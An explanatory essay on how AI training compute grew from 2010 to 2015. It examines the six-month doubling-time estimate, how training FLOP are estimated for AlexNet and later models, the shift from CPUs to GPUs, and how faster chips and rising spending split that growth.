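# Training compute in the deep learning era, 2010 to 2015

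## How was the six-month doubling time measured?

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, calculated the doubling time from a dataset of 123 machine learning systems published between 1952 and 2022. They found that from about 2010, the computation used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months, a fourfold rise each year. Over the previous half-century it had doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The years from 2010 to late 2015 are the first part of the faster growth, when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took over much of AI research.

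Computation, algorithms and data all drive progress in AI, but computation is the easiest of the three to measure. More computation has also tended to bring better performance, so AI forecasters use it to gauge progress.

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "leopard", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which it learns through training. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), compares the output with the right answer, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this for the other training examples, usually going through the whole set many times.

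Each of those multiplications or additions is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its final training run. FLOP/s, with the slash, is the number of these operations a chip does per second. Most of the chips discussed here are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations in parallel.

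Writers express growth in training compute interchangeably as a doubling time, a yearly growth factor, or orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) a year. If compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, and the base-10 logarithm of that factor gives the OOMs a year. A doubling time of 5.7 months therefore means 2.1 doublings a year, which is growth of about 4.3x, or 0.63 OOMs. The old 20-month doubling time means growth of only 1.5x a year. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 if it doubles every six months and about 2,600 if it doubles every 5.3 months.

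### The training compute of a single model

Few papers report their training compute, so researchers usually have to estimate it. Sevilla and his co-authors used two methods from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). AlexNet, an image classifier built at the University of Toronto, is a good example because its creators published enough detail to apply both. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that training took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which ran for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs.

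One method counts operations. Running a single image forward through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each of them a multiplication followed by an addition. The total is then:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 accounts for the backward pass. At each layer, the computer has to find how the error changes with the layer's weights and also how it changes with the layer's input, so that the correction can travel on to the layer before. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide that several of the 2022 paper's authors wrote. One forward pass plus two passes' worth of backward work makes three. (The rounded inputs above actually multiply out to 4.9 × 10^17. OpenAI's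 4.7 presumably comes from less rounded ones.)

The other method starts from the hardware:

2 GPUs × 1.58 trillion FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

Here 1.58 trillion FLOP/s is the chip's theoretical peak, and 0.33 is the utilisation, the share of that peak that training achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. OpenAI assumed the 33% based on its own experience, and the estimate depends heavily on it. When Epoch AI measured single GPUs training image networks of AlexNet's general type, utilisation ranged from 30% to 75%. At 75%, AlexNet's training compute would be 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

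The two estimates for AlexNet differ by about 6%. They differ by at most about 50% in the other examples for which OpenAI published both calculations, and Epoch AI found gaps of no more than 1.7x in its own comparison. These results are reassuring, but the check is possible only for well-documented models. For the rest, Epoch AI sometimes had to guess a good deal. According to its plain-language summary, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), it often assumed a utilisation of 10%, and when a paper did not name its GPU, it often inferred one from the year of publication. At 10% utilisation, the hardware method would give AlexNet less than a third of the figure above.

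Both methods cover only the final training run. Researchers normally train many trial versions before settling on one, but papers seldom report how much computation the trials took, so the dataset leaves them out. The AlexNet entry that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, an annual contest in image recognition, averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which Krizhevsky and colleagues had first trained on a much larger set of 15 million images. The estimate of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP covers only one network trained on the smaller set. These omissions don't distort the measured growth rate as long as the ratio of a project's total computation to that of its final run stayed roughly steady over the years. Published records are too thin to check whether it did.

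### From 123 models to a straight line

To enter the dataset, a system had to involve learning, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially large advance, or use in a notable setting. The 2022 paper calls these systems "milestone" models, while Epoch AI, the research organisation that now maintains the dataset, calls them notable models. Citations take time to build up, so the authors relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward.

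They then removed models with unusually little compute. They compared the logarithm of each model's training compute with that of models published within a year and a half of it, and dropped any that fell more than two standard deviations below the average. This removed five of the 123 models according to the paper's description of its methods, although one of its charts marks seven. They picked the outliers by eye and then chose the cut-off to match, which is a slight weakness. They also kept the high outliers by default, because they wanted to study the models that advance the field. Dropping only low points can tilt a trend line, but they probably removed few models from the early years, because the kinds of system they mention removing, which played poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek, date from 2017 or later in the paper's references.

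Exponential growth becomes a straight line when one plots the logarithm of a quantity against time. The authors therefore fitted

log10(training compute) = a + b × (publication date in years)

and read the growth rate off the slope b, which is in OOMs a year. The doubling time in months is 3.61 divided by b. A statistic called R² measures how well the line fits: it is the share of the variation in the logarithm of compute that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1.

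The 95% interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates how much the slope depends on which models are in the dataset. Each of 1,000 rounds drew models at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and fitted a new line to them. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Each compute estimate was also multiplied by a random number between one half and two, because the two estimation methods had differed by about a factor of two in tests.

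### Several doubling times, not one

The 2022 paper contains several fits, and people who cite it often run them together. The main ones for present purposes are these, with the yearly growth worked out from the doubling time:

| Models fitted | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Growth a year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 | 1.5x | 0.77 |
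| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 77 | 5.6 | 5.1–6.2 | 4.4x | 0.78 |
| Regular-scale, 2012–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 | 4.3x | 0.69 |
| All, 2010–2016 | 20 | 5.3 | 3.9–8.5 | 4.8x | 0.55 |
| Record-setting, 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 | 3.1–11.9 | 3.2x | 0.81 |

The main estimate of the doubling time is 5.7 months, for "regular-scale" models from 2010 to 2022. Regular-scale models exclude a group of far larger models that appeared from late 2015 on. The paper's summary of its main results lists 72 models for this fit, but the detailed results list 72 models and 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. The fit that starts in 2010 has 77 models and a doubling time of 5.6 months.

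The summary entry also seems to mix numbers from different periods. It lists compute rising from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which at the stated rate would take between five and six years, not twelve. Its 95% interval, 4.3 to 9.0 months, is nearly as wide as the one for 2010 to 2016 alone. This hardly changes the central estimate, but the often-repeated range of "4 to 9 months" probably makes the twelve-year trend look less certain than it is.

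Only about 20 of the 98 models that the paper fits for 2010 to 2022 come from before 2016, and only seven of those come from 2010 and 2011, so the six-month doubling time mostly reflects later growth. Fitting the early models alone gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, with an interval from 3.9 to 8.5 months. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 130 at the slow end of that interval and about 43,000 at the fast end.

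Notable models varied widely in training compute. If the 20 models were spread evenly over the period, an R² of 0.55 would mean that a typical model was about a factor of ten above or below the trend line. A paper could earn its citations with a clever idea tested on small images or with a system trained for weeks. Epoch AI's current list includes two models from December 2014 whose training compute differs by a factor of almost 500,000.

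Among record-setting models, those that used more training compute than any before them, compute doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, with an interval of 3.1 to 11.9 months. This estimate is based on seven models. Its R² of 0.81 overstates how good the fit is, because each record is by definition higher than the last. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting lines to records, which a few exceptionally expensive projects can dominate. The intervals for the record-setters and for all early models overlap too much to show whether the largest training runs grew more slowly than the rest.

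### How well the estimate stands up

The authors list the weaknesses of their analysis and answer each one. Some of the answers are better than others.

The researchers expect most of the individual estimates to be right to within a factor of about two, and they point out that the bootstrap includes a random factor to account for such errors. That may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current guide to the dataset, gives a margin of three times in either direction even for entries marked "confident", and 31 times for the most speculative. The conclusion still holds, because the models themselves scatter by a factor of ten, so random errors of two or three times add little and tend to cancel out. A bias that drifted over time would matter more. If the estimates had gone from accurate in 2010 to three times too high or too low by mid-2015, the true doubling time would be about 6.1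 or 4.7 months, respectively, instead of 5.3. Both figures are well inside the published interval.

The authors included their calculations with each entry in the public dataset and had received few corrections to them by the time they wrote the paper.

The small sample is a more serious concern. The authors reply that a larger dataset would include more of the less-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that used less compute. If these papers were spread evenly over the years, they would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. In practice, recent papers are easier to find, and the authors expected a larger sample, if anything, to shorten the doubling time for recent years.

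The long-run estimate of a six-month doubling time has held up well as the sample has grown. The 2022 paper used 98 models. In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the fit with 333 models from 2010 to May 2024 and found that training compute grew 4.1x a year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), doubling about every 5.9 months. Epoch AI's current fit uses 428 models and gives 4.7x a year in its results table, though the headline on the same page gives 4.4x.

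The estimate for the early years has held up less well. When Epoch AI cut its enlarged dataset off at June 2020, the estimated growth rate fell to 3.2x a year, a doubling about every seven months. An ordinary straight-line fit to the 53 models from 2010 to 2015 in the current list, including every outlier, gives a slope of about 0.5 OOMs a year, which is also a doubling about every seven months. The R² is only about 0.3, and the margin of error still includes 5.3 months, so the data for this period support an estimate of "about six months" but not one given to a decimal place.

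The choice of models could also have skewed the estimate. The authors accept that "notable" is partly subjective and that they favoured large and recent systems. They believe this makes their doubling times too long, presumably because the largest models in their data grew more slowly than the others. But if the preference for large systems grew stronger over the years, it would raise the later end of the line and make growth look faster than it was. The authors also took their models mostly from papers in English, which they consider a minor problem since most research appears in English.

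The dataset does not account for unpublished commercial systems. Companies disclose little about closed products, and even published papers sometimes omit the training time. If training compute for the unpublished systems of 2010 to 2015 grew at the same rate as for the published ones, leaving them out does not affect the estimated doubling time. But the dataset cannot show whether it grew faster, so the six-month figure is best read as a measurement of published research.

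Training compute kept growing at about the same rate after 2015. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train regular-scale models doubled every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022. They end the earlier era at 2015 because AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, began a second group of models with roughly a hundred times the training compute of their contemporaries. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, shows the training compute of the largest language models growing 5x a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

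## How did training move to GPUs, and when did the era begin?

Around 2010, researchers began to set records with neural networks trained on graphics cards made for video games. Until then, most had used central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. After Nvidia made its cards easier to program, researchers could train large networks on them roughly 10 to 70 times faster than on a CPU. The move to graphics cards took several years, which is partly why people disagree about when the deep learning era began.

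### Why neural networks suit GPUs

Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. For a whole layer, this is the same as multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs. If the computer processes examples in batches, the inputs form a matrix too. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiply-adds on only two million numbers. No entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip can compute thousands of entries at once.

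A CPU has a few fast cores and uses much of its chip area for caches and control circuits, which help it run complicated programs quickly. A GPU uses most of its area for arithmetic. Nvidia's GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 simple cores.

The bottleneck is moving data between the card and the computer's main memory. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) multiplied two matrices of that size on a GTX 280 in about 20 milliseconds, most of which went on these transfers. (They put the arithmetic at 0.5% of the time, which looks too low because two billion operations would take at least 2 milliseconds at the card's peak speed.) To reduce the transfers, they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large chunks.

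### From pixel shaders to CUDA

Early users had to express their calculations as graphics operations. GPUs in the mid-2000s ran small programs called pixel shaders, which calculate the colour of each pixel in a shape. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, stored their matrices as rectangles of pixels and used about twenty shaders to train a simple two-layer network. A shader could not carry results from one pixel to the next, so even adding up a row of numbers took several passes.

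The gains were small. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the largest network 3.3 times as fast as the researchers' own code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's optimised maths library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which cut the GPU's advantage to about 1.5x. On the smallest network, the GPU was slower. An ATI card reached 7x, but its arithmetic was less precise and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

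Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) reported similar results for convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. These networks slide small filters across an image and use the same weights at every position, which helps them recognise shapes wherever they appear. The researchers rearranged the filtering into matrix multiplications, which alone made training and recognition 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on a CPU. A GPU version raised the speedup to between 3.1 and 4.1 times.

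In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a platform for programming its GPUs in a language similar to C. Programmers could now write ordinary code for thousands of parallel threads instead of describing their computations in terms of triangles and pixels. The threads are grouped into blocks, and those in the same block share a small, fast memory and can wait for one another's results. Buck, who had joined Nvidia by the time the 2005 paper came out, led CUDA's development.

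Raina and his co-authors used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Their GTX 280 was 13 times as fast as a dual-core CPU on a network with 0.6 million weights and 73 times as fast on one with 45 million. They attribute the larger speedup to the GPU's better use of large matrices, but their timings suggest that it came mostly from the CPU slowing down disproportionately on larger networks. Between the two middle sizes they tested, the number of weights rose about ninefold, and the GPU took 7.5 times as long while the CPU took 31 times as long. On a different design, built from many small matrices, the GPU was only about 10 times as fast as the CPU.

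GPUs made much larger networks practical. Raina and colleagues estimated that training a network with 100 million weights would take about a day instead of several weeks. The published deep belief networks they listed for comparison had fewer than four million weights.

### Records before AlexNet

The 2009 paper reports only running times. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) also reported better accuracy, in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. At IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, they trained plain, fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. They used backpropagation, the standard training method since the 1980s, and slightly distorted the digits afresh on each pass so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error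 rate of 0.35%. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%.

That network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train on one GTX 280. The card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU, so the CPU would have needed about six months. Cireşan and his co-authors counted more than 10^15 weight updates per network. At six operations per update (two forward and four backward), that is roughly 6 × 10^15 FLOP, about an eightieth of AlexNet's training compute.

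They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. But researchers could gain from moving from CPUs to GPUs only once. A 40-fold speed-up equals a little over five doublings of training compute, or less than three years of growth at the measured pace.

The group then turned to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used GTX 480 and GTX 580 cards to train networks in days instead of months. Just replacing an older GTX 285 with a GTX 480 made their program two to three times as fast. Their networks set records on two sets of object images, with error rates of 2.53% on NORB (photographs of toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten categories), and matched the group's earlier 0.35% on MNIST. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, later named this line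 of networks DanNet, after Dan Cireşan.

Later that year, researchers won a traffic-sign recognition contest in San Jose by averaging the predictions of several of these networks, a method known as a committee. The committee's error rate was lower than the 1.19% that people scored on the same images. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, calls it the first system to beat humans at visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. In 2012 another committee cut the MNIST error rate to around 0.2%. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but he also writes that GPU-trained networks of this type were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", since the ingredients were older.

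In speech recognition, part of the industry had committed to deep learning before the ImageNet contest of September 2012. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Deng, Yu and Hinton organised a workshop in 2009 on the premise that the field needed deep networks to get past its remaining obstacles. By early 2012 this had become the dominant view, and a joint paper by four leading speech groups, including Hinton's, made the case for it that year.

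### A thousand machines or three

It was not yet obvious that GPUs were the best way to train very large networks, and Google tried using large numbers of ordinary servers. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns useful features by learning to reproduce its input, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Although the images had no labels, one neuron came to respond to human faces and another to cat faces, so people remember it as the "cat" network.

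The system ran on 1,000 machines for three days. The network was too big for a single machine, so Google's software split each copy across 169 machines and ran five copies in parallel on different parts of the data. A separate set of servers collected the weight updates from all five.

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment at Stanford with off-the-shelf parts. Andrew Ng co-authored both papers. Each Stanford server held four GTX 680 gaming cards. Communication was the main difficulty, because a GPU could process an image in milliseconds, but sending a gigabyte of weights to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. The group therefore linked its servers with InfiniBand, a much faster type of network, and gave each GPU its own region of the image.

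| | Google | Stanford, smaller network | Stanford, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Best neuron for faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Best neuron for cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The percentages are the share of test images that the best single neuron classified correctly. Always answering "no" would have scored about 65%, so the cat neuron was only ten points better. The larger Stanford network did worse than the smaller one on every object tested, and Coates and colleagues admit that they had not found a way to benefit from the extra size. They describe the larger network as 6.5 times the size of the previous record holder, a different Google network, and it was about 11 times the size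 of the cat network.

The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported that Google's machines cost about $1 million and the GPU system about $20,000. The $20,000 presumably covers the three-server version, because the 64 cards in the full cluster, at around $500 each, would alone have cost more than that.

The comparison shows how much cheaper such a network could be, but it is a poor way to compare GPUs with CPUs. If each of Google's cores could do about 15 billion FLOP/s, a plausible figure for the time, the cluster had a theoretical peak of about 240 trillion FLOP/s, more than six times that of the 12 GPUs. Much of that capacity must have gone unused, or Google trained for many more passes. Some of the cluster's cores did no arithmetic and only read or sent data.

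The cat network's training compute is hard to pin down because Le and colleagues give neither a FLOP count nor the number of passes they made through the 10 million images. Unlike a convolutional network, theirs used each weight once per image, so one pass took about 6 × 10^16 FLOP (a billion weights, times 10 million images, times six operations per weight per image). Eight passes would put the network level with AlexNet. The hardware method, with the same assumed core speed and 10% utilisation, gives about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which would mean a hundred passes and more than ten times AlexNet's total.

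Le and his co-authors also tested the network on ImageNet. After further training with labels, it identified 15.8% of images correctly among 22,000 categories, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. Without the unlabelled training it reached 13.6%, so most of the improvement came from training a big network on labelled images, the approach AlexNet used.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 60 million weights. They trained it on two GTX 580s because one card's 3 gigabytes of memory could not hold a network as large as they wanted. Each card held half of the neurons, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers, which kept the traffic between them low. The two-card network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card version with half as many filters in its convolutional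 layers.

Some of AlexNet's design choices saved computation. Its neurons output zero when their total input is negative. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network of such neurons reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the usual S-shaped response.

In the 2012 contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The Toronto entry missed the right answer on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network missed only about 18% on a similar set of images. The network behind the usual compute estimate would therefore have won easily on its own. Over the next two years, deep convolutional networks became the dominant approach in the competition.

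In March 2025 the Computer History Museum and Google published AlexNet's original source code. Many programs that circulate as "AlexNet" are reconstructions from the paper, but historians and engineers can now check what the team ran. The code grew out of cuda-convnet, a CUDA program Krizhevsky had already written to train convolutional networks on small images, which fits the view that AlexNet scaled up something that already worked.

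### 2010 or 2012?

Most accounts date the deep learning era from AlexNet. Sevilla and his co-authors accept that the date is debatable but prefer 2010, because they find earlier examples of each thing that made AlexNet notable: its size, its depth, its use of GPUs and its margin over older methods.

Sevilla and colleagues' examples of large networks are much weaker than the evidence on GPUs and records. The 100-million-weight network of 2009 was larger than AlexNet, but its creators used it to measure speed and did not show that it could recognise anything. One of the IDSIA networks of 2010 had nine hidden layers, more than AlexNet, but it made more errors than a network with five. The evidence on GPUs is stronger because researchers had been training neural networks on them for at least seven years. For records, Sevilla and colleagues cite the IDSIA results and a 2010 language model by Mikolov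 and co-authors that beat all its competitors on a test based on Wall Street Journal text.

Earlier work had not combined all of this on a large and difficult task. MNIST digits are 28 pixels across and CIFAR-10 photographs are 32. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million full-colour photographs at a much higher resolution.

The compute data don't show whether the era began in 2010 or 2012. The authors see no jump at either date, and the doubling time for regular-scale models is 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 and 5.7 if it starts in 2012. These figures are close partly because moving the date removes only five of 77 models. Adding the models of 2010 and 2011 to the earlier, slower era changes its doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months and slightly improves the fit, raising R² from 0.77 to 0.83, so these few models are compatible with either trend.

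AlexNet's training compute was roughly in line with the trend for the period. It used 80 times as much compute as the IDSIA digit network had two and a half years earlier, which works out to a doubling about every five months, although two models are a very small sample. For measuring growth in compute, 2010 is therefore a reasonable starting point, and 2012 would work nearly as well. AlexNet is a better marker of when computer vision researchers changed their minds. After 2012, they had a strong reason to spend more on training.

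## What made training runs grow from 2013 to 2015?

AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012. By the end of 2015, the best-known models took around 10^19 FLOP or more, mainly because researchers gave each run more GPU time and used faster chips. Most of the figures below come from worked examples that OpenAI published with its 2018 analysis.

| Model | Date | Developer | Task | Hardware | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
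|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sep 2012 | University of Toronto | Images | 2 GTX 580 | 5–6 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| ZFNet | Nov 2013 | New York University | Images | 1 GTX 580 | 12 | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| DQN | Dec 2013 | DeepMind | Atari games | Not given | Not given | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| VGG | Sep 2014 | University of Oxford | Images | 4 Titan Black | 14–21 | 8.5 × 10^18 |
| GoogLeNet | Sep 2014 | Google | Images | CPUs | Not given | 0.8–4 × 10^18 |
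| Seq2Seq | Sep 2014 | Google | Translation | 8 K20 | 10 | 7.3 × 10^18 |
| ResNet-152 | Dec 2015 | Microsoft | Images | Not given | Not given | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Dec 2015 | Baidu | Speech | 8 or 16 Titan X | 3–5 | 2.1–2.6 × 10^19 |

GoogLeNet's range is a rough estimate because *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) does not report the number of passes through the training images. The network needs about 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, so training it for 74 passes, as VGG was, would take 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues thought a few high-end GPUs could train it within a week. Four of the GPUs used to train VGG, running for a week at 33% utilisation, would do about 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

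Two other entries are less certain than they look. OpenAI's published inputs for Seq2Seq multiply to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, not 7.3 × 10^18, although its separate estimate from GPU time, 8.1 × 10^18, is close to the lower figure. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 16 GPUs running for five days. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) gives these as its highest values, but also reports that training would take three to six weeks on a single GPU. That single-GPU time is consistent with three to five days on 8 GPUs, and at the reported 3 trillion FLOP/s per GPU it amounts to only 0.5–1.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

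### How the endpoints change the growth rate

Anyone can calculate a doubling time from two models, but the answer depends heavily on which two.

| From AlexNet to | Months | Growth in compute | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | 14 | 1.1x | About 80 |
| VGG | 24 | 18x | 5.7 |
| Deep Speech 2 (higher figure) | 39 | 55x | 6.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 39 | 22x | 8.7 |

Deep Speech 2 and ResNet-152 came out in the same month, but the doubling times for training compute calculated from them differ by two months. If Deep Speech 2 took only 10^19 FLOP, the doubling time calculated from it rises to almost nine months. The doubling time calculated from VGG coincidentally matches the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022.

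Growth was also uneven. Compute barely rose between AlexNet and ZFNet, then grew 16-fold in the ten months to VGG and at most about threefold in the next 15 months. Except for ZFNet's, the corresponding doubling times all fall within or just outside the interval of 3.9 to 8.5 months that Sevilla and colleagues give for early models, so they can't narrow it.

### What the extra compute bought

VGG is the clearest case of more compute bringing better results. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) kept the standard convolutional design but used small filters and many more layers. VGG used about 21 times as much computation per image as AlexNet but made slightly fewer passes through the same images, so its 18-fold increase in training compute came entirely from the larger network. The best single VGG network missed the right answer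 on 7.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 18% for a single AlexNet.

Adding layers reduced error only up to a point. When Simonyan and Zisserman went from 11 layers to 16, the error rate fell from 10.4% to 8.8%, but a 19-layer version trained the same way had an error rate of 9.0%. ZFNet had cut the error of a single network to about 16% by using smaller filters and steps in its first layer, with almost no more compute than AlexNet.

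GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 6.7%, ahead of VGG's 7.3%, although it did less than a tenth as much computation per image. It saved computation mainly by compressing the data before applying filters that required a lot of computation. In one module, applying 32 filters, each five pixels across, directly to 192 channels of data would have taken about 120 million multiply-adds. GoogLeNet first combined the 192 channels into 16 and then applied the filters, which took about 12 million in total.

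The contest result slightly overstates GoogLeNet's advantage over VGG. Both teams averaged the outputs of seven networks, but Szegedy and colleagues also ran each network on 144 different crops of every photograph. A single GoogLeNet network given one crop had an error rate of 10.1%. When single networks were compared, VGG had the lower error rate, 7.0% against 7.9%, so its extra computation did improve accuracy somewhat.

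Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained GoogLeNet and an 11-layer VGG. GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with 4.3 times less compute. Each pass used about 2.6 times as much compute, but GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes. VGG was ultimately more accurate than AlexNet but took more compute to reach any given level of accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the newer designs because Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) smoothly for every network except AlexNet, a change that often improved measured efficiency by two to four times.

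DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen with about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's training compute. Its network was small, at around 2.5 million multiply-adds per input. OpenAI lists other influential work from 2013 and 2014 that used little compute, including generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and the Adam training method. It also lists a translation model that introduced attention, a way for a network to focus on the relevant words of a sentence. That model came out in the same month as Seq2Seq and took about a fifth of the compute.

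In speech recognition, compute and training data grew together. Deep Speech 2's networks did nearly eight times as much computation per example as Baidu's previous system, and the English version trained on 11,940 hours of recordings instead of about 7,000. Deep Speech 2 made up to 43% fewer errors than the previous system. To test the effect of depth separately, Amodei and colleagues kept the number of weights at 38 million and increased the number of recurrent layers (layers that carry information forward through time) from one to seven, which cut the word error rate from 14.4% to 9.5%.

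### Faster chips, cheaper chips and more spending

The hardware method of estimating compute can also split the growth between AlexNet and Deep Speech 2 into its causes:

3.8 (faster chips) × 7.3 (more GPU-days) × 1.5 (better utilisation) ≈ 42

The total is 42 instead of 55 because this method gives a lower figure for Deep Speech 2. AlexNet used 11 GPU-days and Deep Speech 2 used 80, if it ran on 16 GPUs for five days. In that case, the number of GPUs rose eightfold and the length of the run hardly changed. If Deep Speech 2 ran on 8 GPUs for four days, the factor for GPU-days would fall to 2.9 and faster chips would be the largest cause of growth. The factor of 1.5 for utilisation is also uncertain, because Amodei and colleagues measured their utilisation of about 50%, but OpenAI assumed the 33% for AlexNet.

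Faster chips are not the same as cheaper computation. Nvidia launched the GTX 580 at $499 in 2010 and the Titan X at $999 in 2015. The Titan X was 3.8 times as fast but cost twice as much, so price-performance only rose 1.9-fold. The 42-fold growth therefore becomes:

1.9 (cheaper computation) × 1.5 (better utilisation) × 14.6 (more spending) ≈ 42

GPU costs were small. If each card lasted two years, AlexNet's final run accounted for about $8 of its GPUs' purchase price, and Deep Speech 2's for about $110. Buying Deep Speech 2's 16 Titan X cards would have cost about $16,000. These figures exclude electricity, other server hardware, salaries and trial runs.

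Spending also contributed more than cheaper chips in long-run estimates. In a dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that price-performance rose by 0.12 OOMs a year, doubling about every two and a half years. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier combined that trend with the compute data and estimated that the cost of a final training run grew by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2009 to 2022. Training compute grew by about 0.7 OOMs a year, so cheaper chips account for roughly a sixth of the growth, about the same share as from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2.

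For 2009 to August 2015 alone, Cottier used data on 23 systems to estimate that costs grew by 0.55 OOMs a year (90% interval 0.34 to 0.75). This estimate assumes that every system's hardware followed the average price trend. Using the prices of the GPUs that researchers trained on raises it to 0.84, but only nine systems had the necessary data, and Cottier gives the result little weight. Spending between AlexNet and Deep Speech 2 grew by about 0.36 OOMs a year, near the bottom of the first interval. Costs clearly rose faster than chips improved, but the early data aren't enough to determine precisely how much faster.

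### Spreading a run over several GPUs

Training on more GPUs required a way to split the work among them. The usual approach was data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the network. The software divides each batch of training examples among the GPUs, and each GPU calculates how the weights should change based on its share. The GPUs then exchange and average these changes, and all make the same update before starting the next batch.

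In data parallelism, GPUs split each batch and must exchange results after it, which takes time. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013), Yadan, Adams and colleagues trained a copy of AlexNet at Facebook and found that 100 passes through the data took 10.5 days on one GPU, 7 days on two and 7.2 days on four. With four GPUs, each had only 64 of the 256 examples in a batch, too few to keep it busy. Adding model parallelism, in which each GPU holds part of the network, as in the original AlexNet, cut the time on four GPUs to 4.8 days.

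A bigger batch gives every GPU enough work and reduces the number of exchanges per pass, but it also reduces the number of weight updates. Beyond a certain batch size, the network learns more slowly and may end up less accurate. This limit is the main reason adding GPUs brings diminishing returns, since each GPU has too little to do unless the batch grows too.

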